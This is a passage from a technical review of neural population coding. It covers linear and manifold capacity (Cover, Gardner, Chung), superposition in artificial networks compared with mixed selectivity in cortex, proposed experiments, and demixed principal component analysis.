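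In the part of mouse cortex that handles whisker touch, cells without obvious tuning can also affect behaviour. Gauld, Packer and colleagues, in *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited*, trained mice to report whether the left or right whiskers had moved. Stimulation influenced the mice's perception mainly through neurons that did not encode the whisker movement. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, mice learned to detect the activation of about 14 arbitrarily chosen neurons, and their detection stopped improving once about 37 were activated. The number they needed fell with practice, so the brain can learn to read new sets of cells, as theories of flexible readouts require. Detecting that a set of cells is active is still much easier than using its pattern of activity to tell many conditions apart.

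### What a decisive experiment would change

The stimulation experiments above targeted cells selected at random or by their response to a single stimulus, so none tests nonlinear mixing directly. The fly experiment that disrupted inhibition of the Kenyon cells came closer, but it changed the activity of the whole layer. *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state* notes that most work on how cortical activity influences behaviour has been correlational.

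A decisive experiment would weaken the interaction between two variables in each neuron's response without changing the effect of each variable alone. The made-up neuron 3 fires most for picture A under rule 1. Researchers would lower its rate by 2.5 spikes per second for picture A under rule 1 and for picture B under rule 2, and raise it by the same amount for the other two combinations. Its average rate for each picture and each rule would stay the same. As a control, they could make changes of the same size that leave the interaction intact.

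They would have to do this in many cells at once, with different changes in each, while the animal performed one task that required combining picture and rule and another that required only reporting the picture. If nonlinear mixing matters because it lets a linear readout use combinations, performance should drop only on the first task. If mixing also protects against noise, as Johnston, Palmer and Freedman propose, and the brain's readout can use the extra distance, the animal should also make more mistakes in reporting the picture, especially when it is faint. If performance drops on neither task, the brain probably doesn't depend on the mixing in those cells.

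Parts of the method already exist in mice. Bounds et al. (2023) calibrated the laser for each cell so that stimulation reproduced the spike rates that visual stimuli evoke. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* describes activating scattered V1 cells that share an orientation preference while recording from the surrounding areas. The experiment would also have to lower the rates of chosen cells by precise amounts, in an area where the animal's task depends on nonlinear mixing.

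## How much a population can hold

Researchers often cite capacity as an advantage of a neural code, but they measure it in different ways. They may count the conditions a readout can sort into arbitrary groups, the objects it can tell apart despite changes in their appearance, or the features it can recover when several are active at once. A population can have high capacity by one measure and low capacity by another.

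### Sorting points into groups

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many dichotomies a linear readout can produce. For P points and N adjustable weights, counting the threshold as one weight, the number is

C(P, N) = 2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1)]

where (P−1 choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of P−1. The points only need to be in general position, which means that they have no special alignments, such as three on a line or four on a plane. Otherwise their arrangement makes no difference.

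The formula comes from adding one point at a time. Each dichotomy of the old points gives at least one dichotomy of the larger set, with the new point on one side or the other. It gives two if the boundary can pass exactly through the new point. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one weight, so C(P, N−1) of the old dichotomies give two, and C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1). For the four combinations of picture and rule and a readout of two pure neurons, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, which matches our earlier count by hand.

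When there are twice as many points as weights, the readout can produce exactly half of all dichotomies. The table shows how sharply this fraction changes around that ratio in a large population.

| Points per weight | Separable dichotomies, 8 weights | Separable dichotomies, 100 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89% | More than 99.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 18% | 0.08% |

Theorists put the capacity of a linear readout at two points per weight because a large readout can produce nearly any division of the points into two classes below that ratio, and almost none above it.

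In the two-object memory task, a readout of pure neurons has eight weights, including the threshold. By Cover's formula, it can produce at most 781,312 of the 16,777,216 dichotomies of the 24 conditions, or 4.7%. A readout with 12 weights could produce half of all the dichotomies, and one with 24 could produce all of them.

The true number of dichotomies for pure neurons is lower than 781,312, because conditions built from combinations of variables are not in general position. For example, the four corners of each face of a cube lie on a plane. The formula gives 128 dichotomies for three binary variables, but the true number is 104. For four variables, it gives 3,882, but the true number is 1,882.

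The two-object study estimated dimensionality as the base-2 logarithm of the number of dichotomies a readout could produce. Cover's count shows that this estimate can differ from the number of weights in the readout. With eight weights, a readout can produce 781,312 dichotomies of the 24 conditions, and the logarithm is about 19.6. When a readout can produce every dichotomy, as it could for the recorded population, the logarithm is 24, even if the readout has more than 24 weights. For the simulated pure neurons the study's estimate was below 8, presumably because it counted only dichotomies that a classifier could produce reliably from noisy responses.

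### Requiring a margin

Cover's count includes dichotomies that a readout can only just produce, with some points almost touching the boundary. A little noise would push those points across. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated the capacity when every point has to be at least a margin κ away from the boundary. For points in random positions, the number of points per weight, α, is given by

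1/α(κ) = (1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is the bell curve itself. The unit of κ is the standard deviation of the output that a readout with random weights would give. With no margin α is 2, as Cover found. It falls to 0.96 for a margin of 0.5, to 0.52 for a margin of 1 and to 0.20 for a margin of 2. A readout with 100 weights that could sort about 200 points with no margin can therefore sort only about 52 with a margin of 1.

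Cover's result holds for any points in general position, whereas Gardner's is an average over random points in a large population. Her formula is a guide to how quickly capacity falls as the safety margin grows, but it is a poor predictor for any particular set of 24 conditions, because recorded conditions are rarely random.

Both results assume that the two groups are about the same size. If the readout has to pick out only a small fraction f of the points, capacity rises roughly as 1/(f|ln f|). A readout can therefore recognise one face among thousands much more easily than it can split the same faces into two arbitrary halves.

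### From points to object manifolds

A neural population responds differently to an object, such as a dog, when the object's distance, angle or lighting changes. Together, these responses form the object's manifold, and a readout that recognises the object has to put all of them on the same side of its boundary. *Neural population geometry* defines manifold capacity as the critical number of object manifolds per neuron that a linear readout can separate.

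Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, first put limits on this number. If the manifolds shrink to points, capacity is 2. At the other extreme, each manifold extends without limit in D directions. The readout's weights must then be perpendicular to all D directions, or part of the manifold would cross the boundary. P objects use up P × D weights in this way and leave N − PD to separate the P manifolds from one another. Setting P equal to twice that remainder gives

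P/N = 2 / (1 + 2D)

So if objects vary in 10 dimensions, 1,000 neurons can hold somewhere between 95 and 2,000 objects.

To narrow that range, Chung and colleagues looked at which parts of a manifold affect a readout. The boundary with the widest margin depends on only one point from each manifold, its anchor point, which changes with the grouping and the positions of the other manifolds. The manifold's effective radius, R, is the typical distance of its anchor points from its centre, as a fraction of the centre's distance from the origin. Its effective dimension, D, measures how many directions the anchor points spread over. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) combines R and D into a single manifold width.

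If D is more than about 5, and no extra margin is required, the capacity is approximately

α(R√D / √(1 + R²))

where α is Gardner's function. In other words, separating manifolds is like separating their centres with a margin that grows with the size of the manifolds.

| Effective radius | Effective dimension | Objects per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (points) | – | 2 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.53 |
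| 0.1 | 100 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.07 |

When the manifolds' radius is small, doubling it reduces capacity about as much as quadrupling their dimension D. As the radius grows, capacity approaches 1/D, so further increases have little effect.

The effective dimension of a manifold depends on how large the manifold is compared with its distance from the origin. Chung and colleagues give the example of an ellipsoid with ten long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. When the ellipsoid is relatively small, its effective dimension is about 14, the participation ratio computed from the squared lengths of the axes. As it grows, the short axes begin to affect the readout, and the effective dimension climbs towards 200. Two laboratories could therefore report different dimensions for the same object's manifold if they varied the object's size or lighting over different ranges.

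The theory assumes many neurons, many objects, random groupings and manifolds that point in unrelated directions. An animal usually needs only a few groupings, and those are not random, so a brain area with low manifold capacity could still support everything the animal does.

### How correlations between objects change the answer

Uri Cohen and colleagues applied the theory to image-recognition networks in 2020. They found that capacity rose from early layers to late ones, as the manifolds became smaller, lower-dimensional and less correlated with one another. Vision scientists had long proposed that the visual system "untangles" objects stage by stage, and this work made that untangling measurable.

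Real manifolds do not point in unrelated directions. The centres of the manifolds for "dog" and "wolf", for instance, are likely to be close together. Cohen and colleagues corrected for this by removing a few directions that the centres shared. Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022), in *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, derived a formula that includes correlations from the start. For spheres with no extra margin, and for a given number of dimensions, capacity depends only on the ratio

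r√(1 − λ) / (r₀√(1 − ψ))

Here r is the radius, r₀ is the distance of the centres from the origin, λ is the correlation between the axes of different spheres and ψ is the correlation between their centres.

Correlated centres lower the capacity. If ψ is 0.75, the centres are effectively half as far from the origin. Spheres with a radius of 0.1 and 25 dimensions then behave like spheres with a radius of 0.2, and capacity drops from 0.96 to 0.53 objects per neuron. Correlated axes raise capacity because a readout can ignore the same direction for every object, such as the direction in which a change of lighting moves all the responses. With perfectly correlated axes, the spheres are as easy to separate as points. The cube used earlier to illustrate generalisation has this property, since changing the colour moves the activity in the same direction whatever the shape.

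Wakhloo and colleagues tested their formula on ResNet50, a network trained here on photographs without labels. The formula's predictions matched the capacity they found by direct simulation, while the earlier correction significantly overestimated the capacity of the later layers. In networks whose late layers have strong correlations, a rise in capacity measured with the earlier correction may therefore be partly an artefact. Cohen's finding may still hold, because the size of the error depends on the network. Chi-Ning Chou and colleagues have since extended manifold capacity into a method for recorded data that accounts for correlations, and applied it to recordings from several species.

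### Object manifolds in the mouse

Froudarakis, Cohen and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to mouse visual cortex in *Object manifold geometry across the mouse cortical visual hierarchy*. The mice, most of them untrained, watched films of three-dimensional objects whose position, size, pose and lighting kept changing, while the researchers imaged neurons in V1 and nine other visual areas. For the capacity analysis, the researchers used four objects and samples of 128 simultaneously recorded neurons.

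Capacity was higher in three areas at the side of the visual cortex (LM, AL and LI) than in V1, and lower in the rest. The researchers traced the increase to the manifolds' smaller radius and lower dimension. A decoder trained on some positions, sizes, poses and lighting conditions and tested on others gave the same ranking, generalising best in these three areas. In a separate experiment, mice that had learned to tell two objects apart did about as well on new views as on familiar ones, as such a code would allow.

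The decoding results are better evidence than the capacity values. The theory describes large numbers of objects, and there were only four here. The researchers also used Cohen's code, which contains the earlier correction for correlations, and a reviewer asked whether their estimate of dimension excluded noise. Trial-to-trial noise makes a manifold larger, so an area with more reliable cells could have a higher capacity even if it represented objects in the same way.

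The same reviewer suggested that LM, AL and LI might have done well because their neurons respond to the upper part of the visual field, where the objects may have appeared. Froudarakis and colleagues had repeated the decoding with neurons whose receptive fields lay within the same 20° of visual space, and the three areas still did better. They did not report that control for capacity. The reviewer also noted that a simple model of the retina reached about 58% correct, not far below the mice's roughly 65%. The study gives good evidence that object identity is easier to read in these areas than in V1. It is less certain whether the cortex achieves this by reshaping object manifolds or partly by sampling a more useful part of the scene.

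### Reading back many features at once

The counts so far are for a population that represents one condition or object at a time. With superposition, a layer of an artificial network may have to represent several features together. Suppose there are m possible features, at most k are active at once, and each active feature adds its own direction, scaled by its strength, to the activity of d neurons. How large must d be?

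Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that the number of features a model can hold depends on whether the features only have to be stored as directions or also have to be readable by linear probes. For features to count as readable, they require one fixed probe per feature to recover that feature's strength to within an error ε, for every combination of up to k active features with strengths between −1 and 1.

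A simple construction shows that a width of order k² log m is enough. Give every feature a random direction of length 1, and use the same direction as its probe. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, the total interference from k active features stays below ε. Random directions overlap so little that a layer with

d = 4k² ln(m) / ε²

neurons has room for them. For a million features, 10 active at once and an error below 0.5 (enough to tell an on-off feature's two states apart), this comes to about 22,000 neurons. Squaring the number of features to a trillion only doubles the width, but doubling the number of active features to 20 quadruples it.

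Garg and colleagues also proved that the width has to grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) × log(m/k), so no arrangement can do much better. Their proof uses the table of products between every probe and every feature direction. Each probe has to respond to its own feature, so the diagonal entries are close to 1. The table can have no more independent rows than there are neurons, and a table with few independent rows and a diagonal close to 1 can't be close to zero everywhere else. If the layer is too narrow, every sizeable group of features must therefore contain a pair that interferes. A theorem about graphs then implies that some probe picks up interference from at least 2k other features. At least k of these push its output in the same direction, and switching on those k together produces an error larger than ε.

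The proof requires each probe to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, but the probe doesn't have to point the same way as its own feature. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which the directions of different features are almost parallel, each probe is almost perpendicular to its own feature, and the probes still work. This is impossible if all the vectors have lengths close to 1, because each probe then has to line up with its feature. A high correlation between two feature directions, in a brain or a network, therefore doesn't by itself show that a readout would confuse them.

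A more powerful decoder needs far fewer neurons. Results in compressed sensing, mostly from the 2000s, show that a width of order k log(m/k) is enough if the decoder can search for the smallest set of features that explains the activity. One standard method, basis pursuit, picks the combination of features with the smallest total strength among those that would produce the observed activity. Doubling the number of active features from 10 to 20, out of a million, then raises the required width by a factor of about 1.9 instead of 4. But the search is a nonlinear optimisation, not a single weighted sum. A brain would need something like the competition between neurons in the sparse coding model, which takes time to settle.

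### Every pattern or most patterns

The quadratic growth comes from guarding against the worst case. In a random pattern, some interference is positive and some negative, and most of it cancels. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) studied a readout that takes one weighted sum per feature, subtracts a constant and sets negative results to zero. They asked only whether it correctly identifies which on-off features are active.

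If the active features are random and the feature directions are spread out evenly enough, the readout succeeds with high probability for up to about d/log m active features. If it must succeed for every pattern, the limit is only about √d, even for the best-spaced directions analysed. For the layer of 22,000 neurons, a rough calculation that treats the interference as bell-shaped suggests that the readout would be correct for most random patterns with about 200 active features, 20 times as many as the worst-case construction allows.

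Garg and colleagues found that adding a bias and a nonlinear activation function to a linear probe does not significantly increase the number of features a layer can store. In an example from Shi and colleagues, however, such a readout recovered two rare features from one dimension, which no linear readout could do. The two results are compatible because Garg and colleagues don't allow even rare failures. The readout in the example fails whenever both features are active, and it scores well only because this almost never happens.

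For natural inputs, the useful width probably lies between the two limits and depends on which features occur together. Features in language or vision tend to occur in related groups, so the patterns are not random, but a network trained on such inputs could assign non-interfering directions to features that often occur together.

### Which results apply to artificial networks

The counts measure different things. If each feature in the million-feature layer appears alone, the layer's activity takes a million positions, or about 45 points per probe weight. By Cover's theorem, almost no random split of those points into two halves is linearly separable. A linear probe can still detect any one of the features, because it only has to separate one point from all the others, and such splits are a tiny and unusually easy subset of the possible ones. A layer can therefore hold many features in superposition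 even though a linear probe can separate almost none of their arbitrary groupings.

| What has to be readable | Readout | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A random grouping of points | Linear | 2 points per weight |
| A random grouping of objects that vary in D dimensions | Linear | Between 2/(1 + 2D) and 2 objects per neuron |
| Any one of m features, for every pattern of k active | Linear | Width grows nearly as k² log m |
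| The active on-off features out of m, for most patterns of k active | Linear with a threshold | Width grows roughly as k log m |
| All m features, for every pattern of k active | Sparse optimisation | Width grows as k log(m/k) |

Cover's theorem is about points and flat boundaries, so it applies unchanged to artificial networks. It is most useful there as a warning about linear probes. A probe that reads 4,096 units and has a threshold can fit any labelling of 4,097 examples in general position, and half of all labellings of 8,194. A probe's success on its training examples therefore doesn't show that the network represents the concept, and researchers need to test probes on other examples.

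Manifold capacity also applies directly to artificial networks, as the results on image networks show, but we can compare two networks, or a network and a brain area, only if the objects vary in the same ways and are the same objects. It doesn't measure how many features a layer holds in superposition. A layer could raise its manifold capacity by discarding everything except object identity, while representing fewer features.

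The feature results are about artificial networks, and the linear bound is the relevant one when the next layer has to use every feature in a single step. The feature results assume that activity is a sum of feature directions and that few features are active at once, and researchers have to check both assumptions in each network. They also leave out noise in the neurons, so applying them to cortex would require adding that noise and the constraint that firing rates can't be negative.

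A network can store more features than it can compute with. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit about networks of fixed depth that must be able to compute any task in a certain family of logical functions. With m neurons, such a network can produce at most about m²/log m outputs, whereas the number of on-off features that m neurons can store grows exponentially with m.

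## Whether mixed selectivity is the same thing as superposition

Superposition produces neurons that respond to several things, but so do other codes, and the best-known prefrontal recordings probably reflect one of those other codes. A prefrontal cell that responds to both an object and a rule looks a lot like a polysemantic unit in a language model, and some researchers treat the two as one phenomenon. The distinction matters because the limits on how many features a layer can store apply to the cortex only if cortical neurons hold features in superposition.

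### Why researchers link the two

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features into a layer with fewer units and then reconstruct the list. One set of networks had to compress 20 features into five units. A linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network whose outputs could not go below zero did the same when the features were usually active. As the features became active less often, it kept more than five, at first by giving pairs of features exactly opposite directions.

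Elhage and colleagues describe superposition as closely related to the distributed and population codes of neuroscience. They suggest that a small network may be a noisy imitation of a larger one with a unit for every feature.

*From superposition to sparse codes* extends the argument to brains, and pairs "mixed selectivity" with "polysemanticity" as if they were two names for one property. The world probably contains more things worth representing than the visual cortex has neurons, and any one image contains only a few of them. The small networks used superposition under the same conditions. This is a good reason to look for superposition in vision, but it only shows that superposition would be useful there, since a brain could instead leave most of the world's features unrepresented.

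### A test for superposition

Researchers define superposition in slightly different ways, so whether mixed selectivity counts as superposition sometimes depends on the definition. Shi and colleagues require that every feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's, and that a single decoder can recover every feature to within a stated error. They then count the recoverable features per neuron, and the population holds more features than neurons only if this number is above 1. *From superposition to sparse codes* requires only that activity is a linear function of the features and that some feature directions are not perpendicular, which it notes can happen even when neurons outnumber features.

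The three motor neurons used earlier to illustrate latent variables encode x along the direction (4, 2, −2) and y along (2, 6, 4). These directions overlap, at about 71° apart, and a readout can recover both variables exactly, so the population meets both conditions and the looser definition too. But it has only two variables for three neurons, or 0.67 features per neuron. If we call this superposition, nearly all linear mixed selectivity is superposition, and the term no longer implies anything about capacity. The rest of this section therefore requires more features than neurons for superposition, as Elhage and colleagues do. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, also describe superposition as representing more concepts than there are neurons.

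### Rotated features

Suppose one neuron represents feature f₁ and another represents f₂. Now rotate the code by 45°, so that one neuron fires at 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂ and the other at 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂, each plus a baseline. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the features' directions, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), are still perpendicular. If we subtract the baselines, add the two rates and multiply by 0.71, we recover f₁ with no interference from f₂.

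Suppose two neurons encode two features, and their firing rates are a rotation of the feature values. A physiologist recording either neuron would report mixed selectivity, and an interpretability researcher would call it polysemantic. This is not superposition, because there are as many neurons as features and the features don't interfere. It isn't nonlinear mixing either, because each rate is a weighted sum of the features and the rotation adds no dimensions. Finding neurons that respond to several features is therefore not evidence of superposition or nonlinear mixing.

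Whether we should expect rotated codes depends on the layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that in word embeddings (the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words), nothing distinguishes the directions of individual units from any other direction. Where each unit applies its own nonlinear function, that function does distinguish the units' directions, and features sometimes line up with them. Neurons also apply their own nonlinear functions, and their firing rates can't be negative, so there is some reason to expect features to line up with individual cells in the brain.

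A calculation can also require rotated features. One way to multiply x by y is to subtract (x − y)² from (x + y)², which gives 4xy. The units that compute these squares respond to both x and y, but the network has only two variables to represent.

### Clearer directions in visual cortex

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) made the most direct attempt to find superposition in brain recordings. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, they tested whether combinations of neurons have clearer meanings than single neurons. To find the combinations, they clustered images that evoked similar patterns of activity and took the centre of each cluster as a direction in activity space.

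They then collected the five images that most strongly drove each neuron or direction, and used an existing image network trained to recognise objects to score how similar those images were to one another. They also automated a test from other researchers, in which people saw a set of images that strongly drive a unit and chose which of two new images also drives it. The automated version chooses the new image that most resembles any of nine images that strongly drive the unit. It matched people's choices moderately well in the early layers of an image network, with a score of up to 0.71, where chance would be 0.5.

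They applied the method to three sets of brain data:

- responses at 449 recording sites in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex to 1,379 pictures of faces and objects
- responses of 159 neurons in a monkey face patch to 2,100 faces
- MRI recordings from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs

In all three, the directions did better than single neurons or voxels on the automated test. In inferior temporal cortex, some directions stood for faces, keyboard keys, round objects or written characters. Klindt and colleagues plot the improvement in the brain data without stating its average size, but they say the effect in inferior temporal cortex was at least as large as in an artificial network. Their only numerical comparison is for that network, where the similarity score averaged −0.0159 for the clusters and −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder (higher is better). The score's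 units are arbitrary, so we can use these numbers to rank the methods but not to judge how much clearer the directions would seem to a person.

The results are good evidence that studying single neurons is the wrong way to find some visual features, but they are only weak evidence for superposition, because a rotated code with fewer features than neurons would give the same results. In the artificial network, the main comparison used 256 clusters for 256 units, and using 128 or 512 clusters made no difference to the scores. The experiment therefore did not show that the features outnumbered the units.

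The method may also favour clusters under almost any code. All the images in a cluster evoke similar activity across the whole population, whereas the images chosen for a single neuron only need to evoke similar firing rates in that neuron. If similar pictures evoke similar population activity, the images in a cluster will tend to look more alike. In an untrained artificial network, the clusters already did better than the single units. Training changed what the clusters represented, from simple properties such as colour to the category of the object, but the gap can appear in a network that has not learned to pack in many features.

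Combining many neurons also averages out noise, which could explain why the directions were more consistent across scanning sessions than single voxels were. Voxels are also a particularly poor test of superposition because each pools so many cells.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, write that it is uncertain whether brains exhibit superposition at all. They used sparse autoencoders to recode the activity of two image networks, and the recoded activity predicted human voxel responses better than the original units did, by 13.9% for one network and 3.5% for the other. The improvement suggests that the networks and the brain share some features, but it isn't evidence that the brain stores its features in superposition, because they did not recode the voxel responses.

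### Two features on one neuron

The smallest example of superposition with more features than neurons has one neuron and two features. Shi and colleagues work through the case in which each feature is either 0 or 1 and the neuron's activity is

h = f₁ − f₂

Two rectifiers, which set negative values to zero, can read the features back. One estimates f₁ as h when h is positive, and the other estimates f₂ as −h when h is negative. The table shows what happens if each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the other. The last column gives the best linear estimate of f₁ from h, which is 0.05 + 0.5h.

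| f₁ | f₂ | How often | h | Rectifiers' estimates of f₁ and f₂ | Best linear estimate of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90.25% | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.75% | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.75% | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25% | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05 |

The rectifiers fail only when both features are active, which happens 0.25% of the time, and their estimates capture about 95% of each feature's variance. The linear estimate of f₁ captures only half of its variance because it also changes with f₂. When f₂ alone is active, the estimate is −0.45 instead of 0. Making the features rarer doesn't improve the linear estimate, since the two features always contribute equally to the variance of h.

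The linear readouts in the mixed selectivity literature do better than this because they compare their weighted sum with a threshold. A readout that reports f₁ whenever h exceeds 0.5 is wrong only when both features are active. This nonlinear step removes the interference in all other cases. Researchers who search for a feature with a purely linear estimate could therefore wrongly conclude that the population doesn't represent it.

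This code works only because the features are rare. If each were active half the time, both would be active 25% of the time, and the rectifiers would do no better than always guessing the average. Having both features active produces the same activity as having neither active, which is a small case of the superposition catastrophe.

### Why the prefrontal results look different

The neuron in this example has linear mixed selectivity, since its activity is a weighted sum of the features. The theory of Rigotti, Fusi and their colleagues depends on nonlinear mixed selectivity, in which neurons combine features nonlinearly and so increase the number of dimensions in the population's activity. In superposition, by contrast, the population has fewer dimensions than there are features, and the readout has to apply a nonlinear step to remove the interference.

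The two-object memory task shows how much these cases differ. The monkeys had to keep track of three variables, and the researchers recorded 237 neurons. If we count each object in each position as a feature, plus each type of task, there are only 10 features. If we count every condition as a feature, there are 24. Either way, there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own direction.

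Task variables are also rarely absent. A monkey always sees one picture or the other, and one rule or the other is always in force. Experimenters usually present every picture under every rule. If a neuron's rate rose for picture A and fell by the same amount for rule 1, its rate would be the same when both were present as when neither was. Those two cases would make up half the trials if all four combinations were equally common.

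*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes two ways a population can use its patterns of activity. Composition lets features combine freely, while superposition stores many things that rarely occur together. Using more patterns for one leaves fewer for the other. Four on-off neurons have 16 patterns, which can represent four features in every combination or 16 separate items one at a time, but not 16 features in every combination. An experiment that shows every picture under every rule needs composition, which leaves little room for superposition.

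Olah illustrates the difference with coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, a population could have:

- one neuron for each of the 16 combinations
- one neuron for each colour and each shape, making eight
- four neurons that assign each combination its own pattern

Olah regards the first as free of superposition, because each neuron stands for one thing, and the last as the extreme case of superposition. But a neuron that fires only for red squares has nonlinear mixed selectivity with respect to colour and shape. The same 16 neurons can therefore have strong nonlinear mixing and no superposition. A linear readout could still detect red by summing four of them, although Olah argues against saying that the population has a "red" feature.

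The best argument that prefrontal cortex uses superposition is that it has to handle many tasks with a limited number of neurons, which is where Fusi, Miller and Rigotti began their case for mixed selectivity. While an animal does one task, the variables that matter only to other tasks are mostly absent. Over a lifetime, task variables might therefore be numerous but rare, and neurons could reuse directions for variables that never appear together. This would be superposition across tasks, even if the neurons mixed variables nonlinearly within each task. But a few tasks with ten features each could share hundreds of neurons without any of their directions overlapping, so shared neurons alone are not evidence of a shortage of directions. To show a shortage, researchers would have to record from animals that had learned many more tasks than laboratories usually teach.

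### How the cases compare

The table sets out the five codes that can produce neurons with mixed selectivity, or that researchers sometimes confuse with superposition.

| Code | Number of features | Do the features need to be rare? | Readout | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated features | No more than the neurons | No | Weighted sum | None needed, though some calculations use it |
| Nonlinear mixing | A few variables, spread over more dimensions than there are variables | No | Weighted sum and threshold | To let a simple readout learn almost any grouping |
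| Expansion | Fewer input channels than neurons | No, but few neurons are usually active | Weighted sum with learned weights | To make similar inputs easier to tell apart |
| Overcomplete sparse code | More than the input's dimensions, with a neuron for each | Yes | The feature's own neuron | To describe each input with a few active cells |
| Superposition | More than the neurons | Yes | Weighted sum and threshold or rectifier, or a search for the fewest features | To represent more features than there are neurons |

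A single pathway can use several of these. If V1 forms an overcomplete sparse code, for example, the fibres that supply it carry the same features in superposition. Superposition is therefore most likely in narrow stages of the brain that feed much larger ones, whereas nonlinear mixing should be most useful in areas that support flexible behaviour.

### What recordings would show superposition

To tell whether a brain area uses superposition, researchers would need to record all or nearly all of its neurons. Suppose an area represents 1,000 features on 1,000 neurons, and each feature has its own perpendicular direction spread across many cells. If researchers record only 100 of those neurons, the 1,000 directions have to fit into 100 dimensions, so they must overlap. The sample would appear to be in superposition even though the area is not. Recordings of a few hundred cells from an area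 with millions can't rule out that the overlap comes from sampling.

A fly's smell system is a better place to start. The roughly 50 glomeruli that supply the mushroom body are few enough to record together, and far more than 50 kinds of molecule have a smell. Researchers could present several hundred molecules, singly and in small mixtures, and test whether one decoder could identify the molecules in mixtures it had not been trained on. If it could identify many more molecules than there are glomeruli, the population would pass the test for superposition. If it could identify only single molecules, the result would be much weaker, because a code can have a different pattern for every item even if those patterns become unreadable when items are combined.

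Superposition also predicts which mistakes a decoder should make. When two features have overlapping directions, adding one should shift the readout of the other by an amount predictable from the responses to each alone. Features with perpendicular directions should not interfere, even if the same neurons respond to both. Experimenters would have to account for other interactions between stimuli, such as one odour suppressing the response to another, but a shift that grew with the overlap across many pairs of features would be hard to explain otherwise. If the animal confused the same mixtures as the decoder, that would suggest its brain reads features from that population.

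Training could provide another test. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, features shared dimensions when they were rarely active and had their own dimensions when they were often active. Researchers could raise two groups of animals with the same stimuli, but present certain pairs together often in one group and almost never in the other. If the population uses superposition to save space, the directions for those pairs should overlap more in the group that rarely sees them together. If neurons mix variables nonlinearly to support flexible behaviour, the mixing should depend more on whether the task requires the animal to combine the two stimuli than on how often they appear together.

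## Recovering mixed variables with demixing methods and sparse autoencoders

To test for superposition in recordings, researchers have to find the directions along which a population of neurons represents variables. Neuroscientists usually find them using labels that record which stimulus, rule or choice applied on each trial. Researchers who study artificial networks rarely know the features in advance, so they look for directions that give a sparse description of the activity.

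### Undoing a mixture of two variables

Suppose picture (x) and rule (y) each take the value 1 or −1, and two neurons depart from their average rates by

- n₁ = 2x + y
- n₂ = x + 2y

Both neurons have linear mixed selectivity. Inverting the matrix of weights recovers the variables exactly:

- x = (2n₁ − n₂)/3
- y = (2n₂ − n₁)/3

The weights that recover x from the two neurons are 2/3 and −1/3, although x moves the activity along the direction (2, 1). The negative weight on the second neuron cancels the contribution of y. Principal component analysis leaves x and y mixed, because its first component is proportional to n₁ + n₂, or 3x + 3y, and its second to n₁ − n₂, or x − y.

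In a real recording, the weights are unknown, there are hundreds of noisy neurons, and activity changes throughout the trial. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) adapts this calculation to these conditions.

### How dPCA works

Demixed principal component analysis (dPCA) starts with the activity table X, after subtracting each neuron's average rate. It splits the table in the way that an analysis of variance splits one neuron's responses:

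X = X(time) + X(stimulus) + X(decision) + X(interaction) + noise

The first part is the time course that all conditions share. The stimulus part is what each stimulus adds to that time course, averaged over decisions, and the decision part is what each decision adds, averaged over stimuli. The interaction is what remains in the condition averages after subtracting these three parts, and the noise is the variation between trials of the same condition. Each part is a table of the same size as X.

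For each part, dPCA then finds a decoder D, which reads a few numbers from the population, and an encoder F, which turns those numbers back into a pattern across neurons. They minimise

L = ‖X(part) − F D X‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The decoder receives the full activity but has to rebuild only one part of it. Because the parts are uncorrelated, the loss equals

‖X(part) − F D X(part)‖² + ‖F D (X − X(part))‖²

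The first term is the signal that the components miss, and the second is what leaks in from the other variables and from noise.

The solution takes three steps and needs no trial and error:

1. Use ordinary regression to predict the part from the full activity.
2. Run principal component analysis on the predictions and keep the few leading directions, which form the encoder.
3. Combine the regression weights with those directions to get the decoder.

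In the two-neuron example, the regression for the picture finds decoder weights in the ratio 2 to −1, and the encoder points along (2, 1). With noisy neurons, the decoder would keep a little of y if cancelling all of it amplified the noise too much. Kobak and colleagues also penalise large weights to avoid overfitting.

### What dPCA found in frontal cortex

Kobak and colleagues applied the method to four existing datasets. Two came from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that compared two vibrations (832 neurons) or two locations (956 neurons). The other two came from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats that chose a side according to an odour (437 neurons) or a mixture of odours (214 neurons). In each dataset, the components explained nearly as much variance as ordinary principal components, but each depended mostly on one variable.

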